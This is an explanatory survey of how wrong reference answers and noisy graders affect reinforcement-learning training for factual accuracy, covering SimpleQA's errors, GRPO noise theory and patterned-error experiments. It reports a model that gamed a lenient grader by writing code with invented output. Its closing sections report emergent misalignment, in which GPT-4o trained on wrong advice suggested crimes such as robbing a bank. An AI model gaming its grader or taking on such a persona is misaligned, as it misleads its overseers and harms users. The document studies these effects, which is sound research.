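Google researchers later produced a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, described in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Most of the 3,326 questions they dropped were not faulty. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another (119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), questions based on sites that restrict AI crawlers, and questions on over-represented topics. This left 1,218 questions. They then looked for sources that conflicted with each other or with the answer key, corrected some answers in the key, and removed 145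 questions they could not fix.

Those 145 are 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate. The two figures are compatible because the Google team favored hard questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered "incorrectly". This also favored questions with wrong keys, since correct answers to those are marked incorrect. SimpleQA's construction had already introduced some of this bias, because its trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong.

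Haas and colleagues also loosened answer keys that were too exact. SimpleQA's key for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new key accepts anything within about 5%. Between the 1,218-question stage and the end of these repairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change to the model. Accepting a range of numbers accounted for 1.9 of the 4.4 points gained.

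### Who is at fault in a disagreement

A 3% error rate sounds harmless, and for a weak model it nearly is. It matters more as models improve. Let k be the share of questions with a wrong key and m the share that the model answers wrongly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the key alone is wrong on k(1 − m) of the questions, and the model alone is wrong on m(1 − k). The key's share of the blame for disagreements is then

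k(1 − m) / [k(1 − m) + m(1 − k)]

The table below works this out for 10,000 questions with k = 3%. It is an illustration, not a measurement.

| The model errs on | Only the key is wrong | Only the model is wrong | Key at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 2,910 | 7% |
| 10% | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| 3% | 291 | 291 | 50% |
| 1% | 297 | 97 | 75% |

As the model's own mistakes become rare, the number of disagreements caused by faulty reference answers stays fairly steady. In the last row, the model would lose reward for a true answer three times as often as for a false one.

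The calculation assumes a grader that never misreads an answer. It also leaves out questions where the key and the model are both wrong, which produce no disagreement if the two answers match and a disagreement caused by both if they differ. Its weakest assumption is that the key's errors and the model's errors are independent. Obscure facts are hard for both trainers and models, and a model that learned from Wikipedia may repeat the same Wikipedia error that is in the key. Both effects lower the key's share of the disagreements because the model is less often right when the key is wrong, though selecting for difficult questions raises that share.

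A model's position in the table depends largely on whether it can look things up. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 44% of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrongly. At that error rate, if 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, they would cause only about 4% of the disagreements between the model and the key. Haas and colleagues report that models with search score almost perfectly on the same questions, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

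In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed problems from six test sets, mostly ones that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. Of the 308 cases they classified, the question or its reference solution was at fault in 194, the grader in 95 and the model in 19. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were faulty. *SALUS* (2026) also found wrong reference answers in a test of writing database queries.

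The 6% of cases attributed to model error is partly a result of how the team chose its cases. For four of the six sets, they reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed. A capable model that makes occasional mistakes will usually get at least one attempt right, so a high proportion of the remaining questions have bad answer keys. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on such questions can penalize correct reasoning. Developers also raise the proportion of bad keys when they drop questions a model already answers correctly so that they can train on the hard ones.

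## Scattered errors and the learning signal

The effect of wrong answer keys in a training set depends first on whether the errors form a pattern. Scattered errors form no pattern, so learning one does not help a model predict another. For example, one key might give a composer's birth year as 1811 instead of 1810, and another might credit a bridge to the wrong engineer. Researchers studied such errors long before they trained chatbots, and mostly found that models can still learn despite them. Those findings apply only partly to factuality training, because a wrong key stays wrong each time its question comes up.

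### Noisy labels in classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied classifiers trained on data in which some labels are randomly flipped. They assumed that there are two categories and that each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on the example's true category. They altered the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. On an artificial dataset, they reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

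*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains that methods of this kind conventionally assume the labels are correct on average. With two categories, this means the two flip rates add up to less than 1.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went much further with neural networks that recognize images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, and the networks still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, then among 101 labels on pictures of a 3, about eleven are "3" and about ten are each of the other digits. The correct label is only slightly more common than the others, so a network can still learn it but needs a larger dataset. The result also held when the wrong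 labels favoured digits that are easy to confuse.

Both results rely on examples that resemble one another. Thousands of pictures of a 3 share a shape, so no single label matters much, but a question about one person's birth date may have no similar examples. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) notes that flip rates fixed by category are a special case, and that in general the rate can vary from one example to the next. Wrong answer keys are an extreme form of this variation, with an error rate of 100% on one question and 0% on the next.

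### Why random grading errors mostly slow training down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked when GRPO still improves a model if the grader makes random mistakes. They describe the grader by two numbers:

- the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance that a correct answer earns the reward;
- the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance that a wrong answer earns it.

Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is the difference between a grader's true positive rate and its false positive rate. A perfect grader has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a grader that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

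Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is

q = TPR · (1 − p) + FPR · p = TPR − J · p

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected advantages under GRPO are therefore

- for a correct answer, (TPR − q)/σ = J · p/σ;
- for a wrong answer, (FPR − q)/σ = −J · (1 − p)/σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. To get from this gap to the change in p, two more factors are needed. Training can compare correct and wrong answers only if both occur among the samples, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). The update also acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, and converting log-odds into a probability contributes the same factor again. With η as the step size, the result is

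dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves or gets worse. If J is above 0, wrong answers eventually disappear. If J is 0, the reward pushes the model in neither direction, and if J is below 0, wrong answers displace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues show that the same rule holds when there are many different correct and wrong answers. They call this "rate, not fate", because as long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the model improves but not where it ends up.

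The slowdown can still be large. If TPR is 0.75 and FPR is 0.25, then J is 0.5, and a model that is wrong half the time improves at half the speed it would with a perfect grader. When the model is wrong only 10% of the time, it improves at about a third of the speed it would with a perfect grader. Late in training, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader, where t is training time, but only as 1/t if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its current value then requires training time to grow 100-fold instead of 10-fold.

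To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and deliberately corrupted the verdicts. They averaged five runs for each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
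| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The change occurs at J = 0, as the theory predicts, but the near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is more severe than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think overlong answers may have contributed, since their software cut these off and gave them no reward.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. For a model that is wrong 87% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 when the grader rejects many correct answers and 0.68 when it accepts many wrong ones. The paper relates the difference to its late-training rates, but those rates favour the setting that did worse. The equation's prediction for early training fits the results better.

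The claim that noise affects "rate, not fate", slowing learning without lowering final accuracy, is less well established than the threshold. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in the 1,410 steps of training, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would. The runs also omitted the drift penalty, which factuality training commonly uses. According to the paper's own analysis, training with the penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J puts that point closer to the untrained model. With the penalty, noise therefore limits final accuracy as well as learning speed.

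### When the answer key itself is wrong

Rad and colleagues drew the grading errors separately for each answer, so a correct answer that missed its reward once could earn it the next time. But when the answer key is wrong, a grader that reads it properly rejects the true answer every time the question comes up. TPR for that question is therefore 0, and J is −FPR, where FPR is now the share of the model's false answers that match the key. J is then between −1 and 0.

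In the equation, p is the error rate on a single question, and it depends on that question's J. A high average J across questions therefore doesn't help, even if it is at least 0.94, as it is when 97 keys in 100 are right and the grader makes no mistakes of its own.

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question whose answer key is wrong, and five of the answers are true. The advantages under GRPO's formula depend on how many of the three false answers match the key, as the table shows.

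| Eight sampled answers | J | Advantage of answers matching the key | Advantage of the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true, 3 match the wrong key | −1 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 true, 1 matches, 2 are false in other ways | −1/3 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 true, 3 are false in other ways | 0 | – | 0 |

The question has no effect in the last row, but in the other two the true answer becomes less likely even though the model gave it more often than any other answer. This is the opposite of the MNIST result, where a slim majority for the correct label was enough for the model to learn it.

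The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues has a similar effect on long answers. Suppose a retrieved page gives a false date. Of eight biographies, five contradict the page by giving the true date, one repeats the false date, and two omit the date. The biographies contain no other contradictions. The advantages are the same as in the first row, so training makes both repeating the false date and omitting the date more likely.

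Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their analysis in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* on this dependence on the model's own answers. They call a wrong key active if the model has some chance of producing that wrong answer, and inactive if it has none. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability. If the model produces the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, at least one of eight samples will match the key on 0.8% of visits to the question. At 1% this rises to 7.7% of visits, and at 10% to 57%.

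Wrong reference answers to factual questions probably match a model's outputs more often than arbitrary mistakes would. Many contradictions in Wikipedia are between numbers that differ by one, and a model that hasn't reliably learned a year is likely to produce nearby ones. The model may also have learned the same error from Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong key by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive keys, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active keys, they replaced the correct key during training with a wrong answer that the model had generated. They then measured the model's average score on six maths tests and its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions.

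| Share of wrong keys | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | MMLU-Pro, inactive | MMLU-Pro, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 59.0 | 55.5 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.5 | 30.5 |

With 90% inactive wrong keys, the 80 problems with correct keys were enough to raise the maths score by more than eleven points, but with 90% active wrong keys, the model finished below its starting score. The gap between the scores for the two kinds of wrong key varies oddly on the maths tests, from six points at 10% to less than one at 50%, so the individual figures should be treated with some caution.

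### How clean questions can help the others

An update for one question also changes the model's answers to other questions, because all of them depend on the same weights. Yang and colleagues prove that this can rescue questions with active wrong keys, at least early in training. For such a question, let L be the logarithm of the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the answer in the key. On average, each step changes L in proportion to

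γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of questions with wrong keys, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on questions with right and wrong keys. The coupling γ measures how far an update that makes the true answer to a clean question more likely also does so for a question with a wrong key. The true answer gains on the false one if ρ is below the critical share

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

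According to a companion theorem, if the share exceeds that level by a margin that depends on the number of samples, the answers in the wrong keys replace the correct ones.

The critical share falls sharply as the coupling γ weakens. If G_c and G_n are equal, it is 50% when γ is 1, about 9% when γ is 0.1 and about 1% when γ is 0.01. If γ is 0, clean questions can't help. The theorem also assumes that the model initially gives the true answer more often than the one in the key, and that it generates enough samples per question.

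In an experiment where half the answer keys were wrong, Yang and colleagues compared the model's most common answer to each training problem with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose to over 60% both on problems with right keys and on those with wrong ones. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. They call the early phase "Early Correctness Coherence" and base a method on it that replaces suspect keys during training.

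### The dispute over robustness

Before these theories appeared, two papers from 2025 suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of bad reward. One kind rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer, using only training problems where that answer was wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose by 24.1 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels and 21.4 for coin-toss rewards.

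The explanation seems to lie in what the model could already do. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with bad rewards raised the share to more than 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how much credit a step can gain from changing a token's probability. As a side effect, this limit strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Bad rewards generally did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

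*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), however, attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the test problems had been in the model's earlier training text.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the reward for every answer to randomly chosen questions, so that correct answers got 0 and incorrect ones got 1. With 40% of rewards reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared to 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise.

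Another experiment rewarded only phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking answers. The model still peaked at 70.21%, before its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit. So most of the improvement from the initial 5% didn't depend on learning which answers were right. On open-ended requests, a reward model with 75% accuracy trained Qwen almost as well as one with 85% accuracy, but one with 65% accuracy did clearly worse.

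Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, randomly sampled 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to match answers that differed only in format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to remove correct labels from the whole set, which took out 16.4% and left 12,769 problems.

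The two figures are hard to reconcile. If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time. Some correct labels may therefore have remained after the cleaning, although a manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no mistakes. If so, they would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. When every label was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when every label was correct, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other maths tests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. During training, the model earned far more reward from the wrong labels than another copy earned from correct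 ones, because the wrong labels were the mistakes it already made most often. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Labels consisting of random whole numbers did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Accidental matches may explain this. A random number should nearly always be an inactive key, but models do write small whole numbers by accident. Zhu and Kang sampled 16 answers at a time, so a single match among them would get an advantage of +3.87. With no correct keys in the set, these matches may have been almost the only thing the model could learn from.

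Zhu and Kang also tested five variants of GRPO that might cope better with noise. Some discard questions on which all the sampled answers earn the same reward, and some change the limit on each step. One, PGFC, corrects the rewards using known error rates, much as Natarajan and colleagues corrected the loss. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. With half the labels wrong, none of the five beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. PGFC's failure makes sense in terms of J, because a correction based on an overall error rate can't single out the questions with wrong keys and turn their negative J positive.

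Their last experiment used real errors. BIRD is a collection of questions in ordinary language, each paired with a database query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version. This is the most realistic of these experiments, but BIRD's error rate is about twenty times the rate OpenAI found in SimpleQA. Its errors also may not be scattered, since an annotator who misunderstands a database is likely to repeat the mistake.

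### How the theory and the experiments fit together

The experiment by Lv and colleagues agrees with the threshold at J = 0. Reversing 40% of rewards gives an average J of 0.2, and training collapsed at 50%, where the average is 0. On the reversed questions J is −1, but every false answer earns the reward. Because false answers vary, training doesn't steer the model towards a particular one, whereas a fixed wrong key does. The researchers also considered flipping verdicts answer by answer and expected this only to slow learning, a result Rad and colleagues later derived.

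The model that Shao and colleagues trained on wrong labels improved on MATH-500, even though J is negative on every training question whose label is actually wrong. This is consistent with the equation, which describes answers to the training questions, because MATH-500 consists of other problems. A model rewarded for a wrong answer can still learn to finish its working, put the result in the right place and use its most reliable method. That explains why wrong labels and a reward only for putting an answer in the box led to similar scores.

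The two sides' test scores are closer than their titles suggest. Both groups tested a model whose training labels were all supposed to be wrong. Compared with correct labels, these lowered scores by 5.0 points for Shao and colleagues and by 9.0 points for Zhu and Kang after the cleaning. If the loss is roughly proportional to the error rate at low rates, the 1.5 points lost at 10% imply a loss of about half a point at 3%. A developer could easily miss a loss that small in the ordinary variation between runs.

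A model may have learned the wrong keys even if its test score fell only slightly. Its answers to the affected questions could all have changed from true to false with little effect on its score on other questions. Of the comparisons here, only the one that Yang and colleagues made during training covers the affected questions, and there the true answers gained at first and then fell behind.

### Isolated facts

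In mathematics, the coupling γ should be positive because a model that learns to handle fractions on one problem will handle them better on the next, even if that problem's answer key is wrong. Birth dates have no shared method, so learning when Chopin was born doesn't help a model work out when Oscar Niemeyer was born.

Better recall could carry over. If a model has stored the true date but states it only some of the time, training on other questions might teach it to rely on its strongest recollection. Some indirect evidence supports this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that bad rewards can bring out answers that Qwen models had memorized. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with 10% inactive wrong keys, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 35.8 to 86.3. Maths problems can't have taught it that much science, so it must have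 become better at using what it knew or at giving answers in the expected form.

Other evidence suggests that, for facts, training on some questions has only a weak effect on answers to others. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model's answers to questions outside PopQA, then tested it on PopQA. When made to guess, it gave the true answer about as often as before. But their training also rewarded "I don't know", so the result may not apply to training with answer keys.

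The theorem's critical share is also a poor guide for isolated facts. In the formula, the harm to a question grows with ρ, as if every wrong key contributed to it. That is reasonable if the wrong keys reinforce the same bad habits, but a wrong date for one person hardly affects the date the model gives for another. For an isolated fact with a wrong key, the outcome depends on whether the combined effect of many clean questions, each of which may help only slightly, outweighs the effect of that key. With no coupling between questions, the model learns an active wrong key even if it is the only one in the training set, unless the drift penalty or the end of training stops it.

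None of these experiments trained a model on isolated facts with some of the answer keys deliberately made wrong. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking questions that a model answers correctly in about five out of eight samples, replacing some of the keys with the model's own false answers, training on the whole set, and counting how often the model still gives the true answers.

The equation from Rad and colleagues suggests that the facts most at risk are those the model half knows. If the model always gives the true answer, the wrong key has no effect. If all of the model's false answers match the wrong key, p grows fastest when the model is wrong half the time, and about twelve times more slowly when it is wrong 5% of the time. Questions about half-known facts are also the ones that remain when developers drop those the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

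## Patterned errors that a model can learn as a rule

Unlike scattered errors, patterned errors are wrong entries that follow a common rule, slant or source. A model that learns from some of them can therefore predict others, including ones that were not in its training data.

The simplest pattern is a convention applied wrongly throughout. If a biographical dictionary copied British birth dates from the 1740s without converting them to the modern calendar, every one of those dates would be eleven days early. The template that turned 5 miles into 10 kilometres in one of the articles Bayer checked could also round other short distances wrongly.

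Errors can also share a source. In Wikipedia's early years, editors copied many articles from the out-of-copyright 1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica*, along with their mistakes and prejudices. A slant can cover a whole subject. For most of the 2010s, a group of administrators on the Croatian-language Wikipedia kept history articles favorable to Croatian nationalism. Graders make patterned errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference number is 10,000 or more.

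Nobody seems to have measured how many of Wikipedia's errors are patterned. A search for contradictions, such as CLAIRE's, would miss any error that all the relevant articles share.

### Truth against random errors and against one false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on text containing 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version, the wrong solution had a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the right answer is 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The models learned only to predict the next character, and nothing in the text marked either solution as correct.

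To find out which solution a trained model favored, Krestnikov computed

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution. The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem, about twelve on average for random errors. Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so a model that only reproduces what it saw gives half of its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones combined. Its share is 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. A higher share means that the model favors the truth by more than its frequency in the text would explain.

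With random errors, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million weights, and 59.4% on a second set of problems from a different generator. With the single false rule, it was 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but the share was still 49.3% when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. Training therefore gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors but none over errors that followed a consistent rule.

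Smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million weights, had shares below 50% even with random errors. This is partly a flaw in the measure, because small models assign probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text. On a related set of problems, a 3.5-million-weight model trained only on correct solutions had a share of 64.1%, when it should have been close to 100%.

The result for consistent rules has one exception. When the false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, the truth had a share of 55.6% in a model with 86 million weights. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent rules a model will resist.

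The frequency of a consistent false rule matters a great deal. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of cases, and at 80% it did so in 90% of cases. This suggests that a reference's overall error rate matters less than its error rate within the area the rule covers. A biographical dictionary could be 97% correct and still give the wrong birthday for everyone born in Britain in the 1740s.

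### When the model can predict the error

Some errors fall between random errors and a single rule because they vary from problem to problem in a predictable way. Krestnikov created these by adding an offset from a fixed table of ten to the product. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. For example, the product might be 3 too high whenever that number ended in 7. The table below gives the results on new problems for a model with 474 million weights. Krestnikov measured every share except the single rule's against the same list of about 17 possible wrong solutions.

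| How the training text chose the error | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| One rule for every problem | 49.9% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By the last digits of two numbers, added | 49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers, added | 48.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers, which the model never learned to use | 54.8% |
| No errors in the text | 97.2% |

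When the model could not predict which error would appear, the truth had an advantage of about five points, but when it could predict the error from one digit, the truth's share fell almost seven points below 50%. The result was similar for models with up to 3.08 billion weights.

The model still favored the correct solution over the error that the rule chose, giving it 65% of the probability in a direct comparison. Together, the two measurements imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct solution, 24% to the chosen error and a third to the other wrong solutions, which suggests that the model had only partly learned the rule. Krestnikov adds that the correct solution's low share could reflect lower confidence in the correct arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that the correct solution can lose its advantage when errors are predictable, but not that the model comes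 to prefer the predictable error. The calendar mistake is predictable in this way because a model can use the country and year to determine when to apply it.

### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression evidence

An earlier version of the paper argued that models favor the truth because true answers are easier to compress, meaning they follow from a shorter description than a collection of unrelated mistakes. The main evidence came from text in which Krestnikov picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Pair accuracy, which is how often a model rates the correct solution above one particular wrong solution, rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten.

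The rise came from splitting the wrong answers' probability among several false rules. For example, a model that copies the frequencies in its training text might give 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten false ones. The correct solution is then more likely than the false one in every pair, even though half of the probability is on false solutions. When Krestnikov computed the correct answers' share of the probability for the same models, it was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. A second experiment, which made a single false rule longer by storing more constants in it, failed for a similar reason. He now presents both experiments to show how pairwise tests mislead. With random errors and 86 million weights, pair accuracy was 87.4%, but the correct answers' share was only 59.0%.

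A factuality test that compares the true answer with one false alternative can't show whether the model has learned a falsehood in the reference unless that falsehood is the alternative.

A model usually writes its most probable answer, so it is more likely to be correct when the probability of error is split among many wrong answers. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. Splitting may account for some of that gap.

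### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also altered the names of people, places and other things in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. The other always replaced a given name with the same substitute, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs and then rated 2,000 new pairs.

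With consistent swaps, the models rated the original paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the real version. With random swaps, they did so in about 70% of pairs. This need not reflect a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight swapped names, and so many possible false versions that a model that only copied frequencies would rate the original higher in nearly every pair.

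Using the true version's share of the total instead doesn't solve the problem. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 false versions, and a model with 86 million weights, trained on unaltered Wikipedia text, gave the true version only 5.6% of the total. The experiment therefore gives evidence about consistent errors in real text but not about random ones. Almost none of the pairs for the consistent swaps were equal in length either.

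The consistent rule is a controlled version of a problem researchers had already seen in ordinary text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on questions that many people get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that models learn from human writing, and called them "unlikely to be solved by scaling up models", because a larger model predicts human writing better, including its popular mistakes. Factuality training can correct such a mistake if the reference contradicts it, but if the reference repeats it, pretraining and factuality training both push the model towards the same false answer.

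### Patterned errors under a reward

Krestnikov's models were small, and they learned by predicting text in which half of the solutions were wrong and the rest were correct. Errors in the answer key could do more harm in reward training, because a correct answer earns no reward when the key is wrong.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied patterned errors in reward training, but in the grader rather than the reference. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random grading mistakes mostly slowed this improvement. A grader that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

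Graders that accepted wrong answers in a predictable way did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer within a set percentage of the correct one, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code followed by invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

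Among the graders Egashira and colleagues tested, the one most like a reference with patterned errors accepted near misses on only one side of the truth, for example answers that were too high but not too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training than a grader that allowed near misses on both sides, yet the models trained with it ended up worse. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push a model to overestimate or underestimate systematically. A reference whose dates are all a year late might have a similar effect. The effect could be stronger because that reference would not reward correct dates, whereas their grader still rewarded correct answers.

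Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. They class the wrong labels used by Zhu and Kang as errors that a model cannot exploit, which seems reasonable for isolated facts. But if the reference answers in some subject all give dates a year too late, a model that learns to add a year is rewarded on every affected question, and each reward reinforces the habit. Correct answers in other subjects would not necessarily counteract this, because the model could learn to add a year only in that subject. None of these experiments tested whether this happens with factual questions.

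### Effects beyond the wrong answers

Training on wrong answers can also change a model's behavior on unrelated questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure program code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that training on wrong advice has the same effect.

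Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Each question had a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, and the researchers trained each copy of GPT-4o to imitate one kind. They then gave the models 44 other prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers caused substantial misalignment whichever field they came from, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

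The researchers traced the effect to "persona features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of character. The most influential one is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers propose that adopting such a character is an easy way for a model to get better at giving wrong answers, and that the character's other traits come with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text about villains, domination and manipulation.

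The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. But that grader rewarded wrong answers on every question, while an ordinary reference is wrong on only a few.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues tested how much wrong data it takes to misalign a model by mixing correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, with the total fixed at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The 3% error rate that OpenAI found in SimpleQA is about an eighth of the 25% level for health advice.

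The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because the feature for morally questionable characters was already more active at 5%, when the models still gave no misaligned answers. However, they also trained GPT-4o on incorrect maths solutions written by people, which are more like the errors in a real reference. After they excluded models whose writing had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

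Correct data may also undo the damage. A model that became misaligned after training on insecure code lost its misalignment after further training on 120 examples of secure code. A similar number of correct health answers removed nearly all of it. This is encouraging because factuality training supplies far more correct answers than wrong ones. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments was largely a side effect of differences in the length of training answers.

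Other estimates of the threshold vary widely. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers in finance, health and law were wrong. Their paper is hard to rely on because it describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant in one place and as an order-of-magnitude rise in dangerous answers in another. Two of the three authors also work for a company that supplies training data.

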